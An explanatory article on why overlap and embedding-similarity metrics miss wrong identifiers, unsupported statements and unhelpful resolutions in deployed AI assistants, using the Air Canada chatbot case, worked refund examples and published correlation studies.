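# Why BLEU, ROUGE and embedding similarity miss failures in deployed AI assistants

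## How similarity scores work, and a support reply they misjudge

BLEU, ROUGE and embedding similarity are automatic scores for machine-generated text. Each measures how closely the output resembles a reference answer, usually one written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE are overlap scores, which count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. Embedding similarity uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measures how close the two vectors are. Researchers developed these scores for tasks such as translation and summarization, and developers now also apply them to AI assistants that answer customers or search a company's files.

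People who run a deployed assistant mostly want to know whether it gave the user correct information and dealt with the request. An operational failure is an error that matters to the assistant's user or operator, however well the reply is worded.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died in Ontario, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied, fluently and politely, that customers who needed to travel at once "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the reply to book two flights, applied six days after the first booking, and got no refund.

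In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The chatbot's sentence had 42 words, and the error was mainly in four of them.

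### Three kinds of failure

A grounding error is a statement that the documents, records or tool results available to the assistant do not support. Such a statement may be true. An assistant that repeats an out-of-date policy page makes no grounding error, though the customer is still misinformed. The bereavement reply looks like a grounding error, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot had access to the policy page.

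A wrong identifier is a name, number or code that points to the wrong order, file, person or component. It takes up very little of the text, and readers find it hard to catch because a wrong order number still looks like an order number and may well be someone else's.

An unhelpful resolution is a reply that ends the exchange, or sounds complete, without solving the user's problem. Every sentence in it may be accurate. For example, a customer complains that a refund has twice failed to arrive, and the assistant correctly explains the refund policy but does nothing about the missing refund.

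These categories overlap. For example, an assistant that finds one order number in its records but writes another has produced both a wrong identifier and an unsupported statement.

### How BLEU and ROUGE count

Researchers at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002. It compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, where a token is a word or a number. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the program counts how many n-grams in the machine's output also occur in the reference.

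A plain count would be easy to inflate. Take the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "the cat is on the mat". All seven output words occur in the reference, which would give a perfect 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the score drops to 2/7. In general the clipped precision for length *n* is

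$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in output}}$$

where *g* runs over the distinct n-grams in the output. If there are several references, the program uses the largest count that any one of them contains.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies in a brevity penalty. With *c* for the length of the output and *r* for the length of the reference,

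$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Because the formula multiplies them, the score is zero if any precision is zero.

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004, for summaries. Where BLEU divides by the n-grams in the output, ROUGE-N divides by those in the reference, which gives recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers:

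$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in reference}}$$

ROUGE-L does without a fixed *n*. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of *m* tokens and an output of *k* tokens,

$$R = \frac{LCS}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS}{k}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \cdot LCS}{m+k}$$

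Current ROUGE programs report recall, precision and an F-measure that combines them, so a bare "ROUGE score" can mean any of the three.

### Three replies about a refund

Suppose a customer asks what has happened to a refund. The records show that the company has approved it, and the reference answer, in lower case and without punctuation, is:

> your refund for order 48213 was approved today and will reach your card within five days

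It has 16 tokens. Three assistants reply.

- Reply A repeats the reference but gives the order number as 48231.
- Reply B is "we have refunded order 48213 and you should see the money within five days".
- Reply C repeats the reference but inserts "not" before "approved" and again before "reach".

Only reply B is right. Reply A contains a wrong identifier, and reply C contains a grounding error that reverses the outcome of the customer's request. The counts, without stemming (the reduction of words to a common root), are these:

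| | Reply A (wrong number) | Reply B (correct) | Reply C (negated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in reply | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Matching single tokens | 15/16 | 6/14 | 16/18 |
| Matching pairs | 13/15 | 3/13 | 13/17 |
| Matching triples | 11/14 | 1/12 | 10/16 |
| Matching runs of four | 9/13 | 0/11 | 7/15 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| **BLEU-4** | **0.82** | **0** | **0.67** |
| Longest common subsequence | 15 | 6 | 16 |
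| **ROUGE-L F1** | **0.94** | **0.40** | **0.94** |

In reply A, the altered number causes mismatches in one token, two pairs, three triples and four four-token sequences, and everything else matches. The product of the four matching fractions is 0.442, and its fourth root is 0.82.

Reply B shares six tokens with the reference: "order", "48213", "and", "within", "five" and "days". They form three matching pairs and one matching triple but no run of four, so BLEU-4 is zero regardless of the shorter matches. Some programs avoid such zeros by smoothing. Adding 1 to the matches and to the totals for pairs, triples and runs of four raises reply B's score to about 0.17, still far below the other two replies. Stemming turns "refunded" into "refund", which raises reply B's ROUGE-L slightly, to 0.47.

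Reply C scores lower than reply A on BLEU because each "not" breaks up several word sequences. On ROUGE-L, it scores the same as reply A. All 16 reference tokens still appear in the right order, so recall is 16/16, and the two extra words lower only the precision, to 16/18. A team that reported ROUGE as recall, the measure it is named for, would give a perfect 1.00 to a reply that denies an approved refund.

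Adding more references would partly correct reply B's low score, since one of them might be worded similarly. It would not lower reply A's score, because an additional reference can add matches but cannot remove any.

The ranking is odd because every token counts about equally, while only one token causes the harm. A reply that keeps the correct order number but changes "approved" in the reference to the harmless "authorised" has a BLEU-4 of 0.82, exactly the same as reply A, because both changes break the same number of sequences. The small differences between tokens depend on position, since a word at the edge of the text belongs to fewer sequences than one in the middle. If the reply promises the money within "five weeks" instead of "five days", the changed word comes last and BLEU-4 is 0.93, although a customer would care much more about that change than about "authorised".

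### What BLEU and ROUGE were for

BLEU and ROUGE were both designed to compare whole systems. BLEU adds up the matches over an entire test set before dividing, and the main early evidence for it was a high correlation with human judgments of translation quality. Lin checked ROUGE similarly, by measuring how closely summarization systems' average scores tracked the averages from human judges at the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of shared evaluations. In a typical 2004 task, each system wrote a 100-word summary for each of 50 sets of about ten news articles.

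When the scores are used to compare systems, a misjudged sentence does limited damage. Some correct paraphrases score too low and some errors score too high, but if this affects two systems to a similar degree, the better one may still score higher. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) reports how closely BLEU matched human judgments of whole systems and of single sentences, using translations from a 2018 competition. Across five systems that translated from Czech into English, BLEU had a correlation of 0.970 with human judgments (Pearson's coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement). For single sentences, the paper uses Kendall's coefficient, which depends on how often two rankings put a pair in the same order, and BLEU reached 0.233. The two coefficients are on different scales, and five systems is a small sample. Ignoring ties, 0.233 means that BLEU ordered about 62 in 100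 pairs as people did, compared with 50 expected by chance.

Even at the level of systems, the agreement depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues also report results for twelve image-captioning systems, where the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a person's had almost no correlation with BLEU (−0.019) or ROUGE-L (0.090). In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn gave two counterexamples to BLEU's correlation with human judgments of translations, and argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

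Averages also hide rare errors. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 refund replies that match references like the one above word for word, except that one in twenty has the wrong order number. Fifty customers would receive a reply about somebody else's order, yet BLEU-4 over the full set would be 0.99. A competing assistant that got every number right but worded its replies more freely would score far lower, so a team that chose by BLEU would deploy the assistant that makes the errors.

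### Embedding similarity

Reply B scores poorly because its wording differs from the reference, and researchers developed embedding-based scores largely to deal with this problem. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second sentence means the same as the reference.

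Their score, BERTScore, replaces exact matches with degrees of closeness. A tokenizer first splits both texts into tokens, and breaks unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. A language model such as BERT then gives each token a vector. The vector also reflects the surrounding words, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers gets a different one from "bank" in a sentence about loans. For two vectors *u* and *v*, closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

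$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program computes it for every pairing of a reference token with an output token and keeps the best partner for each. With *u*₁ to *u*ₘ for the vectors of the *m* reference tokens and *v*₁ to *v*ₖ for those of the *k* output tokens,

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{i} \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

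Recall looks for a partner for each reference token, precision for each output token. Two tokens may share the same partner.

Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because in practice they occupy only part of the possible range, and a raw score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of an answer is right. To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues rescale them using a baseline *b*, the average score over a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, which have almost nothing in common. A score *R* becomes (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which puts unrelated text near 0. Rescaling does not change the rankings.

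A simpler and very common method turns each text into one vector and takes the cosine of the two vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) describes how to get this vector by pooling, which means combining the token vectors into one. Pooling can use the vector of a special marker token, the largest value in each position across the token vectors, or the mean of all token vectors, which is the default. The method also includes further training so that the cosine between two sentence vectors reflects how close the sentences are in meaning.

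These methods should give reply B a better score. Reply A remains a problem because BERTScore and the default form of pooling both average over tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that the order number is a single token and that the other 15 reference tokens match perfectly. If *s* is the similarity between the correct number and its best match in the reply, BERTScore recall is (15 + *s*)/16. Even if *s* is 0, recall is 0.94, and any similarity between the two numbers raises it. In practice, the other tokens won't match perfectly, because changing a number also shifts the vectors of its neighbours. Researchers have since measured how little embedding-based scores can move when only a number or a name changes.

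One could object that the tokens need not count equally. BERTScore has an option that gives rare tokens more weight, by their inverse document frequency (idf). For a token *w* and *M* reference texts,

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}\right)$$

In a set of 1,000 references, a token that occurs in only one of them would have a weight of about 6.9, and a token that occurs in half of them 0.7. This probably helps somewhat with order numbers, but the tokenizer is likely to break a long number into short pieces that also occur in other numbers, which lowers their weight. The weight also multiplies the similarity the model assigns, so replacing one number with another that has a similar vector lowers the score little, even when the weight is high. The weighting offers no obvious help with reply C, because "not" is a common word and, since it does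 not occur in the reference, the recall formula has no term for it. In the translation tests of Zhang and colleagues, the weighting sometimes helped slightly and sometimes not at all, and they left it out of most of their other experiments.

They also tested the scores on sentence pairs in which swapped words change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, so random guessing would get 0.5. BLEU reached 0.527 and ROUGE-L 0.536. BERTScore was clearly better at 0.685, but it still scored the false paraphrase higher in nearly a third of comparisons. A BERT classifier whose training included such pairs reached 0.831, which suggests that a check built for a known kind of error can do better than a general measure of similarity.

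Some developers of support tools have reached a similar conclusion. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports BERTScore only as a supplementary figure. It argues that the metric does not capture factual accuracy or usefulness for the task, and that a complex customer conversation has no single correct summary to compare against. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that a text can score high on BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore and still include invented statements.

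Unhelpful resolutions are even harder for these scores to detect, because the evidence for them often lies outside the text. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the scores favour resemblance to a reference over the user's success. They also criticise ratings of "helpfulness", because the people or models who give them often do not verify that an answer is correct or that the task is complete. In the refund example, an assistant could send the reference answer word for word and score 1 on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and unrescaled BERTScore, even if nobody had issued the refund and the customer had to write again on the sixth day.

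## Dialogue replies: how far the scores agree with people

A few invented refund replies can show that a similarity score may go wrong, but not how often. To find out, researchers collect replies from real systems, ask people to rate them, and calculate how closely the ratings correlate with the scores. According to *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), evaluation in customer service relies mainly on qualitative assessment and automatic metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore.

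### Twitter chat and Ubuntu technical support

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, used casual chat from Twitter and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems in the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each set and gathered five possible next replies for each conversation. A person wrote one reply, three programs supplied one each, and the fifth was a random line from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies per set from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the conversation. The researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

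They then scored each reply against the one that actually followed in the conversation. Their embedding scores used an older kind of word vector that doesn't change with the surrounding sentence, so the results do not apply directly to BERTScore.

On Twitter, BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs, agreed best with the ratings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.39. The cosine between the average word vectors of the two replies had a correlation of 0.20, and ROUGE had 0.10. On Ubuntu, no score's correlation differed significantly from zero: BLEU-4 had 0.11, ROUGE 0.06 and the average-vector score −0.16. The volunteers agreed well with one another. When the researchers split them at random into two groups, the groups' rankings of the replies correlated at about 0.95 on both Twitter and Ubuntu. With a sample of 100 replies, a weak correlation on Ubuntu is still possible, but a strong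 one is very unlikely.

Even the Twitter result depended partly on features that have little to do with quality. After the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.39 to 0.13. Length also affected BLEU-1, which averaged 0.17 for replies within about six words of the reference's length and 0.10 for the others, although people rated the two groups almost equally.

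The Ubuntu conversations resemble customer support more closely, and the scores did worse on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that correct Ubuntu replies contain specific technical words that the programs rarely produced, and that valid replies to a technical message may also vary more.

### One message, many valid replies

In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone proposes going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A program replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a good reply, but its BLEU score is 0.

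The refund paraphrase in the previous section also scored 0 on BLEU-4, but it meant the same as its reference, so a better measure of meaning could have given it a high score. Here one reply declines and the other accepts, so even a perfect measure of meaning would rate them as different. This is why embedding similarity does not solve the problem. Similarly, if a customer writes that a router keeps losing its connection, a support agent could reasonably ask for the model number, suggest a restart or offer a replacement.

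The opposite error also occurs. In another Twitter conversation, someone who has "never felt more sad" asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. One candidate reply was "i'm just so happy for you". People rated it poorly, but its embedding scores were high, probably because the vector for "happy" is close to the vector for "welcome", a word in the reference.

More references help somewhat. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, collected four more human replies for each message in a set of everyday conversations. They had people rate 500 replies, five for each of 100 messages. With one reference, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L each correlated at 0.14 with the ratings. With five, BLEU-4 rose to 0.23 and ROUGE-L to 0.28, and none of the eleven scores they tested reached 0.30. Most of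 the gain came from the first three to five references, with little more beyond about eight.

### When the content is fixed in advance

The best case for the scores comes from task-oriented dialogue, such as restaurant booking, where answers vary less. In these systems, one component often produces an abstract instruction, such as "inform (food = Chinese)", and another turns it into a sentence. This resembles translation, BLEU's original task, and Liu and colleagues expected the scores to agree better with people's judgments there.

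Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017), in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, tested this on two datasets about restaurants, DSTC2 and Restaurants. They took 20 instructions from each and had people rate five sentences per instruction, again 100 per dataset. They kept the 11 of 18 raters who agreed sufficiently with one another. On DSTC2, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for BLEU-4, 0.45 for ROUGE-L and 0.62 for the best embedding score. On Restaurants, it was 0.26 for BLEU-4 and 0.38 for ROUGE-L. These correlations are clearly higher than those for Ubuntu.

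The correlations look weaker when only the order of the sentences is compared. Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's calculated on ranks, was −0.32 for BLEU-4 on DSTC2 and an insignificant 0.11 on Restaurants. Pearson's can be positive while Spearman's is negative if a few very bad sentences also have very low scores but the rest are in the wrong order. That may well have happened here, since the raters gave most sentences the top mark. Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative value to DSTC2's single reference per instruction. They recommend replacing BLEU with METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms.

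A larger study in the same field, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017), was less encouraging. It compared 21 automatic metrics with ratings of 2,460 sentences about hotels and restaurants, each rated by three people. For single sentences, no metric reached even a moderate correlation with the ratings, and the best overlap score had a Spearman coefficient of 0.30. Overlap scores did somewhat better on the sentences that people had rated least informative, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Novikova and colleagues conclude that the metrics can help developers find cases where a system performs poorly. However, one of the bad outputs in the paper consists only of the words "i" and "but", repeated. Current language models seldom fail like that, and a score that detects garbled text may be little help in finding a wrong fact in a fluent sentence.

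More basically, the result of Sharma and colleagues is weak evidence about support assistants because the instructions in their experiment already contained the right content. Their neural generators wrote placeholders such as "FOOD", and a program then copied in the actual values, so the system could hardly name the wrong restaurant. A support assistant has to work out what the customer wants, find the right record and decide whether a refund is due, and it can go wrong at each of these steps before writing the reply.

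The scores are therefore easier to defend for standard notices, such as a delivery confirmation whose facts come from a database, but even there it is often possible to check the facts directly. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reports slot accuracy, which measures whether the required facts appear in the output, alongside the similarity scores. One of its example sentences includes every required fact, for a slot accuracy of 1.00, but has a BLEU score of 0.34.

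### Newer systems, and a wide spread of results

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, examined LAPDOG, a system that plays a character described in a few sentences and retrieves short stories to add detail. Its developers had used similarity scores both to train and to evaluate it. Zhang and Traum selected 20 dialogues and had two people rate LAPDOG's reply, a simpler system's reply and the original human reply. The human replies were the reference for the scores, which left the two systems' 40 replies for comparing scores with ratings. The two raters' ratings correlated at 0.555 with each other. The first rater's correlated at 0.081 with BLEU and 0.038 with ROUGE, and the second rater's at 0.015 with BLEU and 0.149 with ROUGE.

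The study is small, and Traum was one of the two raters, although neither rater knew which system had written each reply. With 40 replies, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.081 runs from about −0.24 to 0.38. The results also vary by system, with the second rater's correlation with ROUGE-L at 0.40 for LAPDOG's replies and −0.13 for the simpler system's. The study is good evidence that the first rater agreed more with another person than with either score, but much weaker evidence that the true correlation with the scores is near zero.

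In *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues*, Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar (2026) had thirty graduate volunteers each rate 45 summaries of witness interrogations on qualities such as coverage and factual completeness. The mean ratings correlated moderately with ROUGE-L (0.42) and BERTScore (0.58). The paper does not say how many summaries these correlations are based on, but the reported p-values (0.018 and 0.006) would fit roughly 20 to 30 under the usual test. The team also designed an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs against a rubric, and its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ratings.

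Overlap scores agreed with people even more closely in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German. Across 45 solutions to legal problems, 30 written by people and 15 by language models, the correlation with human grades was 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE.

The table shows Pearson correlations for single texts. BLEU means BLEU-4 in the first three studies. The last column uses average word vectors for those studies and BERTScore for the last two.

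| Study | Material | Texts rated | BLEU | ROUGE | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Twitter chat | 100 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Ubuntu support | 100 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Everyday conversation, five references | 500 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Sharma and colleagues | DSTC2 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Restaurants | 100 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
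| Zhang and Traum | Chat in character, first rater | 40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | – |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Interrogation summaries | not stated | – | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| *BenGER* | Legal solutions | 45 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 (15 texts) |

Much of the spread probably comes from how freely a writer can choose the content. Two good chat replies may have nothing in common, whereas two good summaries of the same testimony have to cover the same events, and two good solutions to a legal problem will use many of the same legal terms. Length probably matters too, because a one-line reply contains fewer word sequences to compare than a longer text. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, nearly all BLEU-4 scores were close to zero.

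Noise from small samples is only part of the explanation. *BenGER* also compares BLEU with an LLM judge's grades on three collections of legal tasks. The correlations were 0.58, 0.42 and 0.13, with the last two based on more than 6,000 texts each. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic, found that correlations with human judgment varied widely between task categories and were low on average. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes the published correlations as often absent or inconsistent. A team would therefore have to validate a similarity score on its own assistant's replies before relying on it.

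### Ranking systems and judging single replies

The correlations so far have been for single texts. The gap between whole systems and single sentences in the Czech-to-English results is typical of translation. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) puts BLEU's correlation with human judgments above 0.9 for systems that translate into English and below 0.5 for single segments, which are usually sentences.

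Averaging can produce this gap. Suppose one system is slightly better than another, so its expected score is 0.02 higher, while chance differences in wording change the score of any single reply by about 0.2 (one standard deviation). If we compare one reply from each system, the better system scores higher about 53 times in 100. If each system answers 2,000 questions, the random variation in its average falls to 0.2/√2000, or about 0.0045. The better system then has the higher average more than 99 times in 100, even though the score is no more accurate for any single reply.

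The calculation assumes that chance differences in wording cancel out. They do not if one system habitually phrases things differently from the references, and a larger test set then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. This is one reason Wei considers BLEU safer for comparing systems of the same type. Even when its correlation with human judgments is high, BLEU can rank some systems in the wrong order. For eleven German-to-English systems, Wei reports a Pearson correlation of 0.923 but a Kendall coefficient of only 0.564, so BLEU ordered 43 of the 55 pairs of systems as people did and reversed the other 12.

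Wei also gives examples of single sentences whose BLEU scores disagree sharply with human judgments. One Chinese-to-English system left the name in Chinese characters when translating a sentence whose reference was "lanzmann wrote". The judges considered this translation very bad, but its BLEU score was 0.707. A translation they considered good, about the closure of two factories, scored 0.066. Wei chose these examples from the extremes and notes that good translations with such low scores are rare.

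Overlap scores also rank dialogue systems unreliably. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that no overlap score correlated strongly and positively with people's assessments of the systems, although the human assessments correlated at 0.969 when the researchers repeated them. Gupta and colleagues found that BLEU-2 ranked human replies below those of three of the four programs they tested when it used a single reference, but above all four when it used several.

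A ranking can help operators choose between two versions of a model, but they have to judge single replies to stop a wrong one before it reaches a customer or to find out why an assistant failed. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) argues that correlations between scores and human ratings for single sentences are more relevant because they support error analysis, and finds that these correlations are low.

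### Rare errors behind a moderate correlation

A correlation summarises agreement over all the texts in a sample, so a rare error hardly affects it. Suppose that a score has a correlation of *r*₀ with human ratings when no reply contains a wrong order number. Now put a wrong number into a random share *p* of the replies. People lower their ratings of these replies by *D* standard deviations, and the score does not react at all. The new correlation is

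$$r = \frac{r_0}{\sqrt{1 + D^2\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

If one reply in a hundred has a wrong number and people rate those replies three standard deviations lower, the correlation falls only from *r*₀ = 0.60 to 0.57. A score that missed every wrong number but otherwise matched people's ratings perfectly would still have a correlation of 0.96.

In one murder case, an early draft of an interrogation summary stated that the mistress of the house had entered the apartment and found the owner "and herself unconscious", when in fact the maid had entered. An investigator could not work out from the correlation of 0.58 between BERTScore and the ratings whether BERTScore would have penalised that mistake.

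A low correlation can also be misleading. If nearly all the replies are good, as in the restaurant data of Sharma and colleagues, the ratings vary little, and even a useful score may correlate weakly with them.

Human raters may also miss the error. In the study by Liu and colleagues, volunteers saw a conversation and a proposed reply, and judged whether the reply was sensible in that context. Someone who rates a support reply this way, without the customer's record, cannot tell that the order number belongs to another customer. A fluent reply with the wrong number could then score highly with both the rater and BLEU, which would raise the correlation between them.

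## One wrong number or name: controlled tests of embedding-based scores

A more direct test is to put a wrong order number into a correct text and see whether the score changes. The experimenter knows where the error is, so nobody has to look for it, and an error that is rare in real replies can appear in every test case.

### How the experiment works

1. Take a reference text and a correct text to score against it.
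2. Copy the correct text and change one thing, such as a digit, a name or the presence of "not".
3. Score both versions against the reference.
4. Check whether the altered version scores lower, and by how much.
5. Repeat with an equally small change that does little or no harm, as a control.

The control is necessary because almost any edit moves a text's vector a little. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) creates two versions of a sentence, one with added tokens that negate it and one with added tokens that leave its meaning unchanged. Both versions have the same number of tokens added in the same places. If their vectors move equally far from the original, the embedding reflects the amount of changed text and not the change in meaning.

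### Numbers and names in COMET

Much of the early work was on machine translation. COMET, a translation metric, turns the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation into vectors. Another network, trained on human ratings of earlier translations, uses these vectors to predict a rating. In shared evaluations, COMET's scores had matched human judgments better than BLEU's did.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found that COMET can favor translations with wrong numbers. For each German or English sentence, a program produced 100 candidate translations, and the one COMET scored as most similar, on average, to the others was selected. For a sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, the selected translation had "1980" instead. In a manual check, about 7% of the numbers were wrong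 in translations selected with the 2020 version of COMET, nearly 17% with a 2021 version, and 4.4% with BLEU.

They then ran the controlled test, with random nouns for comparison. The table shows the average drop in COMET's score for German-to-English translations, scored against two human translations.

| Change | Number | Person's name | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character added | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.385 |
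| One character removed | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.314 |
| One character replaced | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.410 |
| Whole item replaced | 0.111 | 0.212 | 0.496 |

The first three rows exaggerate the contrast, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit in a number produces another valid number. The last row is a fairer comparison, and even there a wrong noun lowered the score more than four times as much as a wrong number did.

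BLEU and chrF++, which counts shared character sequences, were more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than to changes in nouns. This is probably because translators choose different nouns but copy the same figures, so changing a figure more often removes a match.

### A small drop that is nearly always there

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to 35 kinds of change, with about 1,000 English translations for most of them. It first measured how often each metric scored the original translation above the altered one. For errors it classed as critical, which include wrong numbers, swapped names and negations, BERTScore did so in 98.1% of cases, COMET in 96.2%, BLEU in 80.3% and ROUGE-2 in 76.9%. An overlap score such as BLEU or ROUGE-2 may not change if the altered word already differed from the reference.

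These results are strong evidence that embedding-based scores can detect a wrong number. If two texts are otherwise identical, BERTScore nearly always gives the correct one a higher score. In practice, though, replies also differ in wording, so the size of the drop in score matters. Karpinska and colleagues expressed it as a fraction of the drop caused by replacing the translation with an empty text. For BERTScore, the drop was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a wrong gender and 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case. A team that set its pass mark low enough to accept replies without capital letters would probably accept most wrong numbers too.

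### When the correct answer is worded differently

The usual minimal pair is therefore a fairly easy test. *ACES* (2022), a set of translation tests that Amrhein built with other colleagues, has three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the correct and incorrect texts are the same paraphrase of the reference except for one number or name. At the second level, the incorrect text is the reference with one change, and the correct text is a close paraphrase. At the hardest level, the correct text is a distant paraphrase instead.

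In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." The incorrect text is the same sentence with "Garza" in place of Madonna. The correct text at the hardest level is "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." Choosing between these two texts is essentially the same as choosing between the copied refund reply with a wrong order number and the correct reply in other words.

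*ACES* groups these tests with others on wrong dates, wrong units and nonsense words. Its results for the group, converted into percentages, show how often each metric preferred the correct text:

| Metric | Correct text preferred |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 29% |
| BERTScore | 47% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 51% |
| COMET, 2022 version | 73% |
| Best MetricX version (a large trained metric) | 86% |

BERTScore's near-perfect accuracy on minimal pairs thus drops to about 50%, which is what guessing would give, when the wrong text looks more like the reference. In the tests with numbers and names, metrics that compared the translation with its source sentence instead of a reference lost much less accuracy from the easiest level to the hardest. *ACES* (2023) found that when developers resubmitted metrics to the same tests, even those that had improved overall had not improved consistently across error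 types.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Embedding models have changed a lot since 2022, and many now build on large language models. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 embedding models on short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". An ideal model would rate closer quantities as more similar. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because of the shared ".5".

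When the models had to order pairs of phrases by closeness in value, they were right 68% of the time on average, and the best reached 75%. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models had no clear advantage. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model scored 69.4% and the largest 68.8%.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models on whole sentences. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an answer with a 20% stake should be placed closer to the question than the same answer with a 5% stake. Thirteen models ranked the two answers correctly 54% of the time on average. The newer models, based on large language models, scored 56%, against 51% for the older type. For four-digit whole numbers, the average across all models was exactly 50%.

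Both studies concern the size of a number, which does not matter for an identifier. Orders 48213 and 48214 are no more alike than any other two orders. A model could fail these tests and still give every number a distinct vector, so the studies give only indirect evidence about identifiers. The effect of shared characters is more worrying, because wrong identifiers often differ from the right ones by one or two digits.

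*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences in which only the number changed. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% scored 0.97. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored higher against "40%" (0.976) than against "3.56%" (0.964), although 3.56 is much closer to 4. The tokenizer splits "3.56" into three tokens, each of which BERTScore has to match to a token in the other sentence, while "4" and "40" are one token each.

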